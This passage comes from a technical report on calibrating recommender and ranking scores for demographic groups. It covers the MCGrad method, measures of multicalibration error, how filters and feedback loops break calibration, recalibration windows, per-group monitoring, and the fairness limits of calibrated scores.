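Further rounds are necessary because each correction changes who has similar scores. In the earlier example, raising the scores of women who were newcomers exposed errors among the other women. MCGrad holds out part of the data and stops just before the round that increases log-loss on it. It then refits on all the data, using that number of rounds. If even the first round increases the loss, MCGrad leaves the original scores unchanged.

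Other safeguards prevent corrections based on too few cases. By default, each leaf must contain at least 160 cases, and the sum of s(1 − s) over those cases must be at least 20. The second condition matters when scores are close to 0 or 1. Among 200 people with a 1% chance of the outcome, there is a 13% chance that nobody has it, and a tree might then push all their scores towards zero. Under the second condition, a leaf with scores of 0.01 needs about 2,000 cases.

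These safeguards also limit what MCGrad can do for small groups. With the default settings, the 100 newcomer women in the table could not have their own leaf. MCGrad is also hard to inspect. Each round has up to 94 trees, and if gender is among the features, the trees can combine it with all the others. LinkedIn ruled out gender as a model input for this reason.

### Measuring multicalibration error

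To compare such methods, researchers need to reduce the errors of many groups to one number. Guy and colleagues, who include several of MCGrad's developers, start with the Kuiper metric for each group, D_g, which is the range of the running total of outcome minus score. They divide it by the amount of noise to expect in a calibrated group of n_g people,

σ_g = √(Σ s(1 − s)) / n_g,

and take the largest ratio, D_g/σ_g, over all groups. Guy and colleagues also multiply the result by the noise level for the whole population, which puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. Tax and colleagues report the ratio itself.

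For newcomer women in the table, D is 0.2 and σ is 0.049 if chance variation is ignored, so the ratio is 4.1. Newcomer men have the next highest ratio of the four combinations, at 2.9. In a large calibrated group, the ratio averages about 1.6 by chance. The largest of many such ratios will be higher. Tax and colleagues treat an error of 3.9 on one dataset as weak evidence of miscalibration.

The groups can come from a list or from a random procedure. Guy and colleagues pick a feature at random, split the population at the feature's median, keep one half at random, and repeat until fewer than ten people remain. Every set of at least ten people along the way counts as a group. Their experiments use up to 1,000 groups.

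Dividing by the noise is essential when groups are this small. In one test, a model predicted which Californian households owned a tablet computer. Isotonic regression cut the Kuiper metric for the whole population from 0.057 to 0.004, and the multicalibration error from 0.057 to 0.017. Without the division by noise, the largest group error would have seemed to rise from 0.41 to 0.53, because that error came from tiny groups whose outcomes varied by chance.

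The adjustment gives less weight to errors in small groups, which is a drawback for anyone concerned with fairness to minorities. At similar scores, an error of 0.2 for 100 people counts the same as an error of 0.02 for 10,000. Guy and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly calibrated population can mask worse errors in small groups, and expect users to fix the large errors first. The metric also treats scores that are too high the same as scores that are too low. A platform looking for under-prediction should therefore also report the size and direction of each group's gap.

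### Tests of MCGrad

Tax and colleagues corrected a logistic regression model on 11 public datasets, each with 11,000 to 3.2 million records. They compared their method with the original algorithm, isotonic regression and DFMC, which uses boosted trees but needs a list of groups. The table gives the average reduction in multicalibration error for a large set of automatically generated groups and for fewer than 15 listed groups per dataset.

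| Method | Generated groups | Listed groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56% | 54% |
| DFMC | 12% | 51% |
| Isotonic regression | 10% | 16% |
| Original algorithm | 1% | 36% |

MCGrad's wide lead on generated groups is partly a result of the set-up, because DFMC and the original algorithm corrected only for listed groups. On the listed groups, MCGrad was only slightly better than DFMC on average and had the lowest error of all the methods on five of the 11 datasets. That is still a good result for a method that received the features but not the groups. Repeated rounds also helped, as a version limited to one round had more than twice MCGrad's multicalibration error on six datasets.

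MCGrad's advantage in speed is much clearer. With 1,000 groups, it takes about 20 microseconds per prediction, compared with about 5 milliseconds for the original algorithm. X considers roughly 1,700 posts for a feed. Scoring them one at a time would take 0.03 seconds with MCGrad and more than eight seconds with the original algorithm.

Meta also ran live tests of MCGrad on 27 models that already had Platt scaling. The MCGrad version was significantly better for 24 of them, and Meta adopted it for those. On a second platform, engineers compared 120 production models with and without MCGrad. Log-loss improved for 88.7% of them, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model picks out positive cases, improved for 76.7%.

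The precision-recall measure fell by at least 2.1% in the worst-affected tenth of models, and by at least 4.9% in the worst-affected tenth in a later test of 65 models. Tax and colleagues examined some of these failures and attributed them mainly to mistakes in the data, such as training on one population and testing on another. Early stopping offers little protection against such mistakes, because the data it sets aside come from the same source as the training data.

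These production figures measure prediction quality, not outcomes for women, minorities or any other protected group. Overall log-loss can improve while a small group's scores get worse. The live tests also compared MCGrad with a single Platt curve, so they don't show whether MCGrad beats separate recalibration for groups the platform already knows about. LinkedIn's test of People Also Viewed was much narrower, but it measured how women and men fared.

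### When ordinary training is enough

Many models may not need the extra step. In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024), Hansen, Devic and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on five tabular, two text and two image datasets. For each dataset, they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups and measured the calibration error of the worst-calibrated group. These are some of their results for a survey of medical spending.

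| Model | No correction | Isotonic regression | Original algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.104 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 |

Naive Bayes, a simple method that often gives overconfident scores, improved a great deal, but isotonic regression achieved most of that improvement with one curve for everyone. The original algorithm could not improve the neural network or the random forest. Across the tabular datasets, multicalibration rarely helped models that were already well calibrated. The main exception was the mortgage application data, where it reduced the worst group's error by 0.03 to 0.07.

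Theory suggests why a good model might need no correction. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) builds on the fact that each step of the original algorithm lowers the model's loss while making the model more complex. If a network's scores were too low for a simple group, a slightly larger network could reduce the loss by raising them. So if no slightly larger network can reduce the loss, there should be no such group. The proof assumes idealised training, as Hansen and colleagues note, so it doesn't guarantee that a real network will be multicalibrated.

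Text and image models benefited more. The original algorithm reduced the worst group's error in five of six experiments, in one case from 0.07 to 0.02. Isotonic regression helped in four of the six, and for a model that detects toxic comments it did better than the original algorithm.

Multicalibration also needs data that could otherwise be used for training. For a neural network on the mortgage data, the worst group's error was lowest when the researchers reserved 40% of the training data for the correction, but accuracy was about two percentage points higher, and at its best, when they reserved 10%. Reusing the training data for the correction avoids this trade-off, but on a credit dataset it raised the worst group's error by 0.05 to 0.1 for many models. The algorithms also need careful tuning, which took one to two hours for a calibration set of 100,000 records. Hansen and colleagues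 recommend trying isotonic regression first and then checking the worst group.

Tax and colleagues say their results contradict this advice, but much of the disagreement may come from what each team measured. Hansen and colleagues measured the worst gap. The multicalibration error in the MCGrad tests measures how strong the evidence for a gap is, so the same gap gives a larger error when there is more data. For a million people who all score 0.4, a gap of just 0.01 gives an error of 20, and the average error in those tests was 29 before any correction. MCGrad can therefore halve the multicalibration error by removing gaps that Hansen and colleagues would consider negligible.

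For a recommender, a gap of 0.01 may still matter, because many candidates have nearly the same score. A sensible course is to start with isotonic regression, check the remaining gaps in the groups the platform cares about, and try MCGrad if those gaps are large enough to change the ranking.

### How much data small groups need

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) studies how many records guarantee a low multicalibration error whatever the data look like. The error is the sum of the gaps between each score and its outcome rate, with each gap weighted by the share of people it affects. Earlier in 2026, Collina and colleagues proved that the number of records needed for a finite family of groups grows as 1/ε³, where ε is the largest error the platform will accept. Halving ε therefore takes eight times as much data. With the older algorithms that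 avoid checking every group, the number of records grew at least as fast as 1/ε⁷, so halving ε took at least 128 times as much data.

Collina and colleagues' method still has to go through every group in the family, which is impossible when the groups are, for example, all small decision trees. Okoroafor's algorithm instead uses an ordinary learning program to find the group with the largest weighted error. It needs about d/ε³ records, where d measures how complex the family is.

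These results give weaker guarantees for small groups, because the error weights each gap by the group's share of the population. If a group makes up a fraction γ of the population and its scores are too low by δ, it adds only γδ to the error. A guarantee of ε = 0.01 therefore limits the gap to 0.1 for a group with a tenth of the population, but only to 1 for a group with 1%, which is too loose to be useful. Limiting the smaller group's gap to 0.1 would require ε = 0.001, and so a thousand times as much data.

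Hébert-Johnson and colleagues measure error within each group, which protects small groups better. Under their bound, making the smallest group ten times smaller requires about 32 times as much data, and halving the error tolerance requires about 45 times as much. Hansen and colleagues left out groups with less than 0.5% of the data because the algorithms overfit when a group has too few cases.

All these figures cover the worst case over a family of groups. Measuring one known group takes much less data. At scores near 0.4, a hundred independent cases are enough to estimate the outcome rate with a standard error of about 0.05. If a platform already suspects that its scores under-predict for a particular group, it should check and recalibrate the scores for that group directly.

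Okoroafor also proves that checking someone else's score can be harder than building a good one. For some families of groups, a fast method can learn a multicalibrated score, but no fast method can even approximate the error of a given score unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. A regulator may therefore have to test only a limited list of groups.

### Groups defined by what the system selects

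A recommender picks the candidates with the highest scores, so errors in those candidates' scores do the most harm. *Multicalibration Yields Better Matchings* (Colini Baldeschi, Di Gregorio and colleagues, 2026) shows that scores can be right on average and still lead to bad choices. Suppose one option is always worth 1 and another is always worth 10. A model scores the first correctly, but scores the second at 100 one time in ten and at 0 otherwise. The second option's average score is correct, but picking the higher score selects the worse option nine times in ten.

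Their remedy is to treat sets of selected options as groups in the family. The new scores must be right on average for the options each rival selection rule would pick using the old scores and for those the system picks using the new scores. Picking the best match by the new scores is then nearly as good as using the best rival rule. If engineers find a hand-written rule that sometimes beats the ranking, they can add its choices to the family instead of building an exception into the system.

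For matches among n people with a precision of ε, the method needs on the order of n^3.5/ε³ records, while testing the rival rules and adopting the best one needs about n²/ε². With 100 people and a precision of 0.1, the method needs 10,000 times as many records, ignoring constants. In return for the extra data, the platform gets more accurate scores and needs only one selection method.

### Groups that nobody can identify at scoring time

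All these methods require the platform to identify a case's groups when it scores the case. Meta's advertising system can identify some groups only afterwards. The system estimates how likely a click on an ad is to lead to a purchase or another "conversion". According to *MARCO*, people who click a button that takes them to the advertiser convert nearly four times as often as those who only like or comment, but the system must score the ad before anyone clicks.

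Suppose 8% of button clicks and 2% of social clicks lead to a conversion, and the two kinds are equally common. A score of 5% is right for clicks as a whole, but too low for button clicks and too high for social clicks. These errors cancel in the total, so ordinary monitoring doesn't detect them. *MARCO* proves that when the rates differ, no single prediction made before the click can be right for both kinds.

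The company tried to reduce the errors while keeping a single prediction. Training the model to predict the kind of click as an extra task made no difference. Using people's past clicks as a feature, and then adding a more elaborate network on top, removed between 1% and 8% of the calibration error. Giving the model a separate output for each kind of click removed more than 99% of it.

The system then combines the outputs into the score it uses for ranking:

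score = λ₁μ₁ + λ₂μ₂

Here λₖ is the chance that someone who sees the ad makes a click of kind k, and μₖ is the conversion rate after such a click. An ad with a 3% chance of a button click and a 1% chance of a social click scores 0.0026. An ad with those chances reversed scores 0.0014. A model that used the average conversion rate of 5% for both ads would give them the same score, 0.0020. In a live test, the new method raised conversions per click by 2.8%.

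The proof still applies here because the ad has only one final score before the click, even though each output is calibrated for its own kind of click. With perfect estimates, the old and new methods would produce the same score. The new method does better because a real model estimates two fairly uniform rates more accurately than one mixed rate.

Hidden groups of people are harder to correct for. Meta learns the kind of click as soon as it happens, so it can train an output for each kind and check the results. A platform may never learn that a member has a disability they haven't disclosed. If disabled members do better than others with identical features, the platform can't score both groups correctly or measure the gap. It would need a new feature that explains why the outcomes differ. Such a feature could separate members with different prospects without revealing anyone's group.

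## Where and when to recalibrate

Whether a score is calibrated depends on the population it is applied to. A correction that is right for the whole candidate pool can be wrong for the few candidates who reach the final ranking, or wrong a month later. Engineers therefore have to decide at which stage of the system to fit a group's recalibration map and how often to refit it.

### How a filter breaks calibration

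In the following example, 1,000 members of group B are possible contacts for a viewer, and an early filter keeps 250 of them.

| Score | Candidates | True rate | Kept by the filter | True rate among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 500 | 0.5 | 200 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 500 | 0.2 | 50 | 0.2 |

The scores are too low by 0.05 on average before the filter and by 0.16 among those that pass it, although the filter changes no score.

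Somani, Ragesh and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, split an error like this into three parts. Write p_b for the share of candidates in score bin b and r_b for their average residual, Y − S. Let p′_b and r′_b be the same quantities among the survivors. The survivors' average residual is then

Σ p_b r_b + Σ (p′_b − p_b) r_b + Σ p′_b (r′_b − r_b).

The first sum is the inherited error, which existed before the filter and is 0.05 here. The second comes from the changed mix of scores. Candidates who score 0.4 grow from 50% of the pool to 80%, and their scores were already 0.1 too low, which adds 0.03. The third comes from selection within score bins. Among candidates who score 0.4, the filter keeps those with better prospects, which adds 0.08.

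A map fitted on all 1,000 candidates would raise a score of 0.4 to 0.5, which removes the first two parts and leaves the third. A map fitted on only the candidates that passed the filter would raise 0.4 to 0.6 and remove all three. The map fitted on all candidates can also make scores worse. If the filter had kept 200 candidates with a true rate of 0.4, their original scores would have been right, and the map would have made them 0.1 too high.

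Somani and colleagues also prove when calibration survives. Let K = 1 if the filter keeps a candidate. A calibrated score stays calibrated among the survivors if and only if, at every score,

Cov(Y − S, K | S) = 0.

Calibrated scores stay calibrated after filtering only if, among candidates with equal scores, the filter's choice is unrelated to the outcome. A filter that uses only the score meets this condition. So does one that uses only the model's own features, provided the score is the best possible prediction from those features. Calibration fails when the filter uses additional information about the outcome, such as more recent clicks.

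For group calibration, the condition has to hold within each group, and it is no longer enough for the filter to use only features the model has. A score may make the best use of its features for the whole population and still be too low for B members with one job title and too high for those with another. A filter that favours the first job title would then leave B members who do better than their scores predict, even though job title is one of the model's features.

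### The test at Microsoft

In Microsoft's advertising system, a model scores how relevant each ad is to a search, filters remove some ads, and an auction chooses among the rest. Somani and colleagues measured calibration against relevance labels instead of clicks. This let them check the scores at every stage, because an ad can be labeled without being shown to a user.

Their test ran for 20 days in two regions and covered 5% of search requests. One version of the system used the original scores, and the other applied an isotonic map to them just before the auction. The researchers had fitted the map on about 500,000 labelled ads that had survived the filters in an earlier week. The table gives the ECE in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

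| Measure | Region 1 | Region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ECE at model output | 156 | 185 |
| ECE before the auction, original scores | 784 | 809 |
| ECE before the auction, recalibrated | 314 | 234 |
| ECE of ads shown, original scores | 633 | 711 |
| ECE of ads shown, recalibrated | 233 | 143 |
| Change in ad coverage | −3.1% | −9.2% |
| Change in click-through rate | +1.0% | +2.0% |
| Change in revenue (not significant) | +0.2% | −0.1% |

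Filtering multiplied the error four- or fivefold. Before the auction, scores were too high by 7.3 percentage points in one region and 7.8 in the other, and selection within score bins accounted for nearly all of that error. No correction at the model's output could have removed that part. Recalibrating on the ads that survived filtering cut the expected calibration error by 60% to 80%, depending on the region and stage. Ad coverage fell mainly because the system stopped showing poorly matched ads whose scores had been too high.

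This is good evidence for moving the correction downstream, though the researchers were testing their own company's system. Simulations on two public datasets also support it. On data from the advertising company Criteo, a filter that used information the model lacked produced gaps roughly ten times as large as those from a filter without that information. On data from a video service, the scores were too low whether the filter kept the candidates that a second model rated highest or those it rated lowest. Engineers therefore can't guess the direction of the error from the purpose of the filter.

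### When filters treat groups differently

Somani and colleagues did not test demographic groups. What follows for groups is an inference from their identity, but a fairly direct one.

Suppose 1,000 members of group A and 1,000 of group B all score 0.4, and 40% of each group would accept an invitation. The filter keeps 500 A members, of whom 200 would accept. It requires more evidence for B members and keeps only 200, of whom 120 would accept. The score is still right for the remaining A members, but the remaining B members have a true rate of 0.6. An auditor who checked the model's output before filtering would find both groups perfectly calibrated, even though the scores in the final ranking under-predict for B by 0.2.

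There are good reasons to expect such differences. *From Models to Systems* (2024) notes that engineers may have built the retrieval stage to predict an outcome other than the one that matters in the final ranking. *Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* (2022) presents selection rules for first-stage models that may be biased or less accurate for some groups. If a filter judges members of group A well and members of group B poorly, the members of A who pass it will be the ones who outperform their scores.

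Recalibrating scores after the filter would rank B's 200 remaining members correctly against A's, but it wouldn't bring back the 280 people from B who would have accepted and whom the filter removed. A platform that corrects only the last stage can therefore report excellent calibration while B continues to lose most of its places at the filter.

### Errors at the top of a ranking

Even without a separate filter, picking the highest scores tends to favor those that are too high. *Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) illustrates this with two ads that each have a true click rate of 0.5. For each ad, the model predicts 0.6 or 0.4 with equal probability, so its predictions are right on average. The system shows the ad with the higher prediction. Three times out of four that prediction is 0.6, so the average prediction for the chosen ad is 0.55.

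This does not contradict the result that selecting on the score alone preserves calibration, because the predictions in the example are not calibrated. Ads that score 0.6 have a true rate of 0.5. A perfect recalibration map would give both ads 0.5.

Real recalibration maps fall short of that, partly because a platform fits them on ads it has already shown and applies them to a much wider pool. Fan and colleagues simulated this difference with Criteo's click data. The model predicted 3.2% too many clicks for the ads with the top 2% of predictions, and 3.9% too many for those in the top 10%. Four standard recalibration methods still left an excess of 1.6% to 2.3%.

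Their remedy pulls every prediction towards the average. If z is a prediction's log-odds and z̄ is the average over all candidates, the new log-odds are

λz + (1 − λ)z̄, where λ = 1 − (variance due to noise) / (total variance).

Training the model twice and comparing the predictions gives an estimate of the noise. Adding this step to the standard methods reduced the excess to between 0.9% and 1.6%, and it never changes the order of the ads.

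Sato found that errors at the top can also go the other way. In data from 1,411 people who had each seen all 3,327 items, one map had an ECE of 0.001 over all items but 0.070 over each person's top 20, where some scores were too high and others too low. The adjustment by Fan and colleagues made the top-20 error worse in almost every case. Sato's method, which fits separate maps for ranks 1 to 5, 6 to 10 and so on, reduced it to between 0.010 and 0.020 on these data. An engineer should therefore measure the direction of the error before applying a remedy that depends on it. Sato's method can't repair the order between groups, because it uses the existing ranking to choose each map.

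Noise may also differ between groups. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) analyses a selector who estimates each candidate's quality with random noise. One group's estimates are noisier, and that group need not be the smaller one. When the selector picks fewer than half the candidates by estimate alone, the noisier group gets more than its share of places, even though the estimates are unbiased.

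Their model also implies that calibration differs between the groups. Suppose true quality has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in A and 1 in B. Among candidates whose estimates are 2 above average, true quality is then 1.6 above average in A but only 1.0 in B. The estimates therefore under-predict for A relative to B at the top of the list. Recalibrating each group separately would fix this by pulling B's estimates further towards the average.

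### When a correction changes its own data

Once a platform applies a new recalibration map, it selects different candidates, and their outcomes become the data for the next map. *On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms* (McMahan and Muralidharan, 2012) shows that this process may never converge.

In one of their examples, two ads have the same raw score, so the map has to give both the same corrected score p. The ads' true click rates are 0.7 and 0.1, and their advertisers bid 4 and 2 per click. The system shows an ad if its bid times p is at least 1.

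| Corrected score | Ads shown | Click rate observed | Next corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Both | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | Only the first | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The map alternates between 0.7 and 0.4 forever. No value of p that shows any ads matches the click rate of the ads it shows. In other examples, the process can stop at many different points, some much less valuable than an uncalibrated score. More data wouldn't help, since the examples already assume perfect knowledge of each observed click rate.

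McMahan and Muralidharan also prove that the conflict disappears if the bid and the search query provide no information about the click rate beyond what is in the raw score. They suggest testing this with experiments that randomly change the mix of ads.

A group correction could cycle in the same way if the platform multiplies the predicted chance of acceptance by another weight, such as how active a member is. While group B's corrected scores are low, the platform recommends only its most promising members, and the scores seem to under-predict. The next refit raises the scores, so the platform also recommends weaker members, and the scores seem to over-predict. A gap that changes sign after every refit is a warning sign of a cycle.

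Moving only halfway to each new estimate would narrow the swings. In the example above, p would end up moving between about 0.5 and 0.6 without settling. Somani and colleagues weaken the loop by fitting before the auction, using labels that cover ads nobody saw. A platform without such labels could fit the map on a small share of requests that it ranks by a fixed rule. This stops the cycle, but the map is calibrated for the fixed rule's selections, not for the candidates most viewers see.

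### How fresh the data should be

Engineers often refit a recalibration map on the latest few hours of data. Liu tested this practice on ten days of advertising records from October 2014, which covered 40.4 million ad views. Liu trained three click models on each of two five-day periods, which started a day apart, and tested them on the four days after each period. Before each test day, Liu fitted a Platt map and an isotonic map on the preceding hours, for a total of 48 corrections. Liu also used three random seeds to check how much the results depended on chance in training.

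With six hours of data, recalibration reduced the ECE by 61% in the best case and more than doubled it in the worst. It increased the ECE in 14 to 17 of the 48 cases, depending on the seed. The next table covers the last three test days in each period, where Liu could vary the number of hours of data without changing the test data.

| Hours of fitting data | Median number of ad views | Corrections that did harm, out of 36 |
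|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90,000 | 15–18 |
| 3 | 280,000 | 16–20 |
| 6 | 740,000 | 13–17 |
| 12 | 1,860,000 | 3–5 |
| 24 | 3,830,000 | 9–11 |

The extra improvement at 12 hours came mainly from covering more hours rather than from having more records. When Liu spread a sample over 12 hours but kept it as small as one hour's data, it kept 88% of the extra improvement. Hours differ, so many records from one hour can all be misleading in the same way. The six-hour samples for these days came from the evening. In the worst case, the scores were 0.7 percentage points too low that evening and 0.3 points too high the next day, so the correction raised scores that were already too high.

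Liu could not fully explain why 24 hours did worse than 12, because a record's age and its hour of day varied together. Recalibrating only when the recent ECE was high did not help either. These results come from a single ten-day log with no demographic groups, so 12 hours is not a general rule. The finding about spreading the sample is more likely to hold for other data.

Spreading the sample helps a small group but can still leave too few records for a reliable correction. A group with 1% of the traffic would have about 19,000 records in 12 hours. At the log's average click rate of 17%, the standard error of its estimated click rate would be 0.3 percentage points. For a group with 0.1% of the traffic, it would be 0.9 points. The average errors on Liu's test days were at most 1.1 points, so the smaller group's correction would often be mostly noise.

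Outcomes that arrive late also limit how recent the data can be. *MTL-MHOL* (2026), a paper on predicting purchases and other conversions, describes a training set that included recent conversions but not recent non-conversions, because people who had not yet converted still might. One model trained on it overestimated a conversion rate of 4.9% by almost four percentage points on average.

Counting everyone who has not yet responded as a refusal underestimates acceptance rates, and can do so by more for some groups than others. Suppose group A's true acceptance rate is 0.4 and group B's is 0.5, but after one day 80% of A's acceptances have arrived and only 60% of B's. The observed rates are then 0.32 and 0.30, so a recalibration map fitted that day would rank B's members below A's.

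### How long a small group's window should be

A longer window contains more cases but also older ones. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) bounds the error from learning on the latest r cases by a sampling term, which shrinks as 1/√r, plus the largest change in the data during that window. Its algorithm chooses a nearly optimal window without knowing how fast the data change.

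The same sum gives a rough rule for groups. Say a group has n independent cases a day near a given score, an outcome rate around 0.5, and a rate that drifts by up to δ a day. With a window of d days,

error ≈ 0.5/√(nd) + δd,

which is smallest when d = (0.25/(δ√n))^(2/3). For a drift of 0.001 a day, this gives the following windows.

| Cases a day | Best window | Error at that window |
|---|---|---|
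| 10,000 | 1.8 days | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 4 days | 0.012 |
| 100 | 9 days | 0.026 |
| 10 | 18 days | 0.055 |

A group with a thousandth as many cases needs a window ten times as long, and its error is still ten times as large. At ten cases a day, correcting B's gap of 0.1 is still worthwhile, but correcting a gap of 0.03 probably isn't.

A platform can reduce this disadvantage by splitting the correction in two. It refits a shared map often, using everybody's data, and adds an adjustment for each group, estimated over a longer window. This works only if the difference between groups changes more slowly than the overall rate, which the platform can check in its own records.

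### Monitoring each group

A group correction can become wrong even if the model ranks the group's members as well as before. After recalibration in the running example, half of B's members score 0.5 and half score 0.3. Suppose B's overall acceptance rate rises from 0.4 to 0.5, while the score distributions of accepters and of decliners stay the same. The odds of acceptance at every score then rise by half. A score of 0.5 now corresponds to a true rate of 0.6, and 0.3 to 0.39, so the scores under-predict for B again. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that equalized odds still holds after this kind of change, while predictive parity can fail. A platform that monitored only error rates would therefore miss the problem. The paper recommends monitoring each group's overall outcome rate. In this example, multiplying B's odds by 1.5 would correct every score.

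Monitoring the whole population is not enough. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) followed three surgical risk models through 1.7 million operations at hospitals for American veterans. They trained the models on 2013 data and tested them every quarter until 2023. In a second version, an automatic detector monitored overall calibration and triggered an update when calibration worsened.

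The updates improved overall calibration but had mixed effects on the gaps between groups. For hospital readmission, they returned the gap in accuracy between women and men almost to its original size. For pneumonia, calibration had deteriorated for men but not for women. Four updates helped men more, so the calibration gap in later years was wider than it would have been without them. This shows that the detector responded to errors in men's scores, though the wider gap does not in itself mean that women were harmed. Women had only 9% of the operations, so if their scores became 0.1 too low, the population's average residual would move by 0.009.

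Davis and colleagues did not test updates for separate groups, and they had too few patients to study races other than Black and white. Drift can also affect more flexible corrections. Tax and colleagues warn that MCGrad's safeguards may be insufficient and that the method can make predictions worse after the data change.

Testing each group separately is better at detecting a decline confined to one group, but it takes more data at the start and must account for the number of groups and tests (*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, 2023). Repeated checks add false alarms even with one group. In a simulation in *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026), ten checks at the 5% level gave a false alarm 21% of the time. Running each check at the 0.5% level reduced this to 3%.

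The stricter 0.5% significance level determines how often a check is worth making. For a group whose scores average 0.4, detecting an average gap of 0.1 with 80% probability takes about 320 independent cases, or roughly one month at ten cases a day. Detecting a gap of 0.05 takes about 1,280 cases, or roughly four months.

### A schedule for a group correction

These results suggest the following routine. The intervals are derived from the calculations above and need adjusting to a platform's own rates of drift.

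1. Fit each group's map on candidates who have survived the filters, at the point where the score determines their place. Measure the group's gap before and after every earlier filter as well.
2. Wait until outcomes have arrived before using a case, and make the wait long enough for the group that responds most slowly.
3. Refit the shared map whenever the model, a filter or a ranking weight changes. This may be daily. *X-split Argus* (2026) describes a click model that engineers update every day because its advantage over the older system shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day without new training. They should score the old cases with the new model before fitting the map.
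4. Refit a group's own adjustment about once per window, which means every two days for a group with 10,000 cases a day and every two or three weeks for one with ten. A small group's data may support only a single upward or downward shift.
5. Test a new map on days later than those used to fit it, and keep the old map if the new one is no better. A random split is too lenient. In Liu's first training period, it understated one model's calibration error on the next day by 38% to 45%.
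6. Check each group on dates fixed in advance, and start a new count every month or quarter so that old, accurate scores don't hide a recent error. For a faster warning, the platform can keep a running total that triggers an alarm once evidence of a gap accumulates. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes such a chart, for which the user first chooses the size of error worth detecting.
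7. After an alarm, look for the cause before refitting. A change in a group's overall outcome rate may need only a shift in its odds, and a new filter calls for a new map. If the gap reverses after each refit, another refit on the same kind of data will only continue the cycle.

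## What a calibrated score can still get wrong

A platform could keep every group's scores calibrated and still treat some groups badly. Calibration doesn't guarantee that a score separates strong candidates from weak ones, or that the recorded outcome is worth predicting. It also provides no information about people the platform never shows to anyone.

### Scores that are too coarse

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* uses redlining, the now illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods, to illustrate the first problem. In the example, a bank wants to avoid lending to Black applicants, who mostly live in areas with high default rates. The bank scores everyone by area alone, ignoring income and credit history. Because Black and white applicants within each area default equally often, the scores are calibrated for both groups, yet they let the bank refuse nearly all Black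 applicants.

Suppose one area has 1,000 loan applicants, of whom 600 have a 95% chance of repaying and 400 have a 50% chance. The average is 77%. If the bank gives every applicant this average as their score and requires 80%, it turns everyone away, including the 600 who would have qualified on their own records.

Averaging can also protect a favoured group. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness (2017)* gives an example from bail decisions in which an algorithm sorts Black defendants, 20% of whom reoffend, into classes with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%. If the algorithm ignores the information that would separate white defendants by risk in the same way, they all get their group's average risk as their score. A cutoff between that average and 40% then detains only Black defendants, although the scores are calibrated and the cutoff is the same for everyone.

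*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* replies that decision-makers should use all the predictive information they have. The redlining bank also loses money, since it rejects good customers. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* found no evidence that organisations leave out information on purpose. But a careless engineer can do the same damage, and an outsider who sees only the scores can't tell whether better information was available.

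An engineer with access to the data can check whether any available feature predicts the outcome among members of one group who share a score. If one does, the score is coarser than it needs to be. Multicalibration automates much of this search.

### A group the model knows little about

Sometimes the platform's records don't contain the missing information. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (Rastogi and Joachims, 2023) describes a college with 12,000 applicants for 500 places. A model estimates each applicant's chance of being qualified, and staff read the files in order of score. The majority group has 10,000 applicants, of whom 1,000 score 0.9 and the rest 0.01. The model has much less information about the 2,000 minority applicants and gives each a score of 0.1.

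The scores are calibrated, and they imply that about 200 minority applicants are qualified. Yet staff will fill the class before they open any minority applicant's file. Recalibration can't help, because 0.1 is already the right average score for minority applicants.

The ranking that Rastogi and Joachims propose takes an equal fraction of each group's qualified candidates at every point in the list. Let R_g be the sum of the scores in group g, which is the expected number of qualified members, and let R_g(k) be the same sum for those in the top k places. The condition is

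R_A(k)/R_A = R_B(k)/R_B for every k.

An algorithm builds the list by comparing the best remaining candidate from each group and adding whichever one keeps the two fractions closer together. In the college example, the fractions never differ by more than 0.07 percentage points. The method preserves the order within each group. The scores must be calibrated within each group, because the method adds them up to estimate how many qualified members each group has.

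The table shows how many files staff would have to read to fill the 500 places under different rules.

| Reading order | Majority files | Minority files | Majority admitted | Minority admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By score | 556 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| In proportion to group size | 543 | 109 | 489 | 11 |
| Equal fraction of the qualified | 462 | 840 | 416 | 84 |
| Random | 4,202 | 840 | 416 | 84 |

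The proposed ranking admits the same numbers from each group as a lottery would, but staff read only about a quarter as many files. They must still read more than twice as many as they would if they ranked applicants by score. Proportional representation hardly helps the minority group, because most of the minority files that staff open belong to unqualified applicants.

Rastogi and Joachims assume that anyone who reads a file learns without error or bias whether the applicant is qualified, so a weak candidate near the top of the list only takes up reading time. A recommender usually has no such review stage. If the 500 places were slots in a list of suggested contacts, ranking by score would produce 450 successes and the fair ranking only 192. The fair ranking therefore suits a recruiter who will read many profiles much better than it suits a panel with ten slots.

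Better information reduces this loss. Rastogi and Joachims simulated two groups with about 15 qualified candidates each. When the model had much less information about one group, their method cut the total unfairness over the whole list from 15.4 to 1.1, but lost about 14% of the advantage that ranking by score had over a random order. When the model had good information about both groups, the loss was negligible.

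That supports the advice of Pleiss and colleagues to get better data or features for the worse-served group. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness (2019)* also prioritizes better information, and warns that an under-represented group can lose out under a common cutoff and under rules that force the groups' results to match. Where better features are expensive or unavailable, extra human review is a reasonable substitute.

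### When the responses are prejudiced

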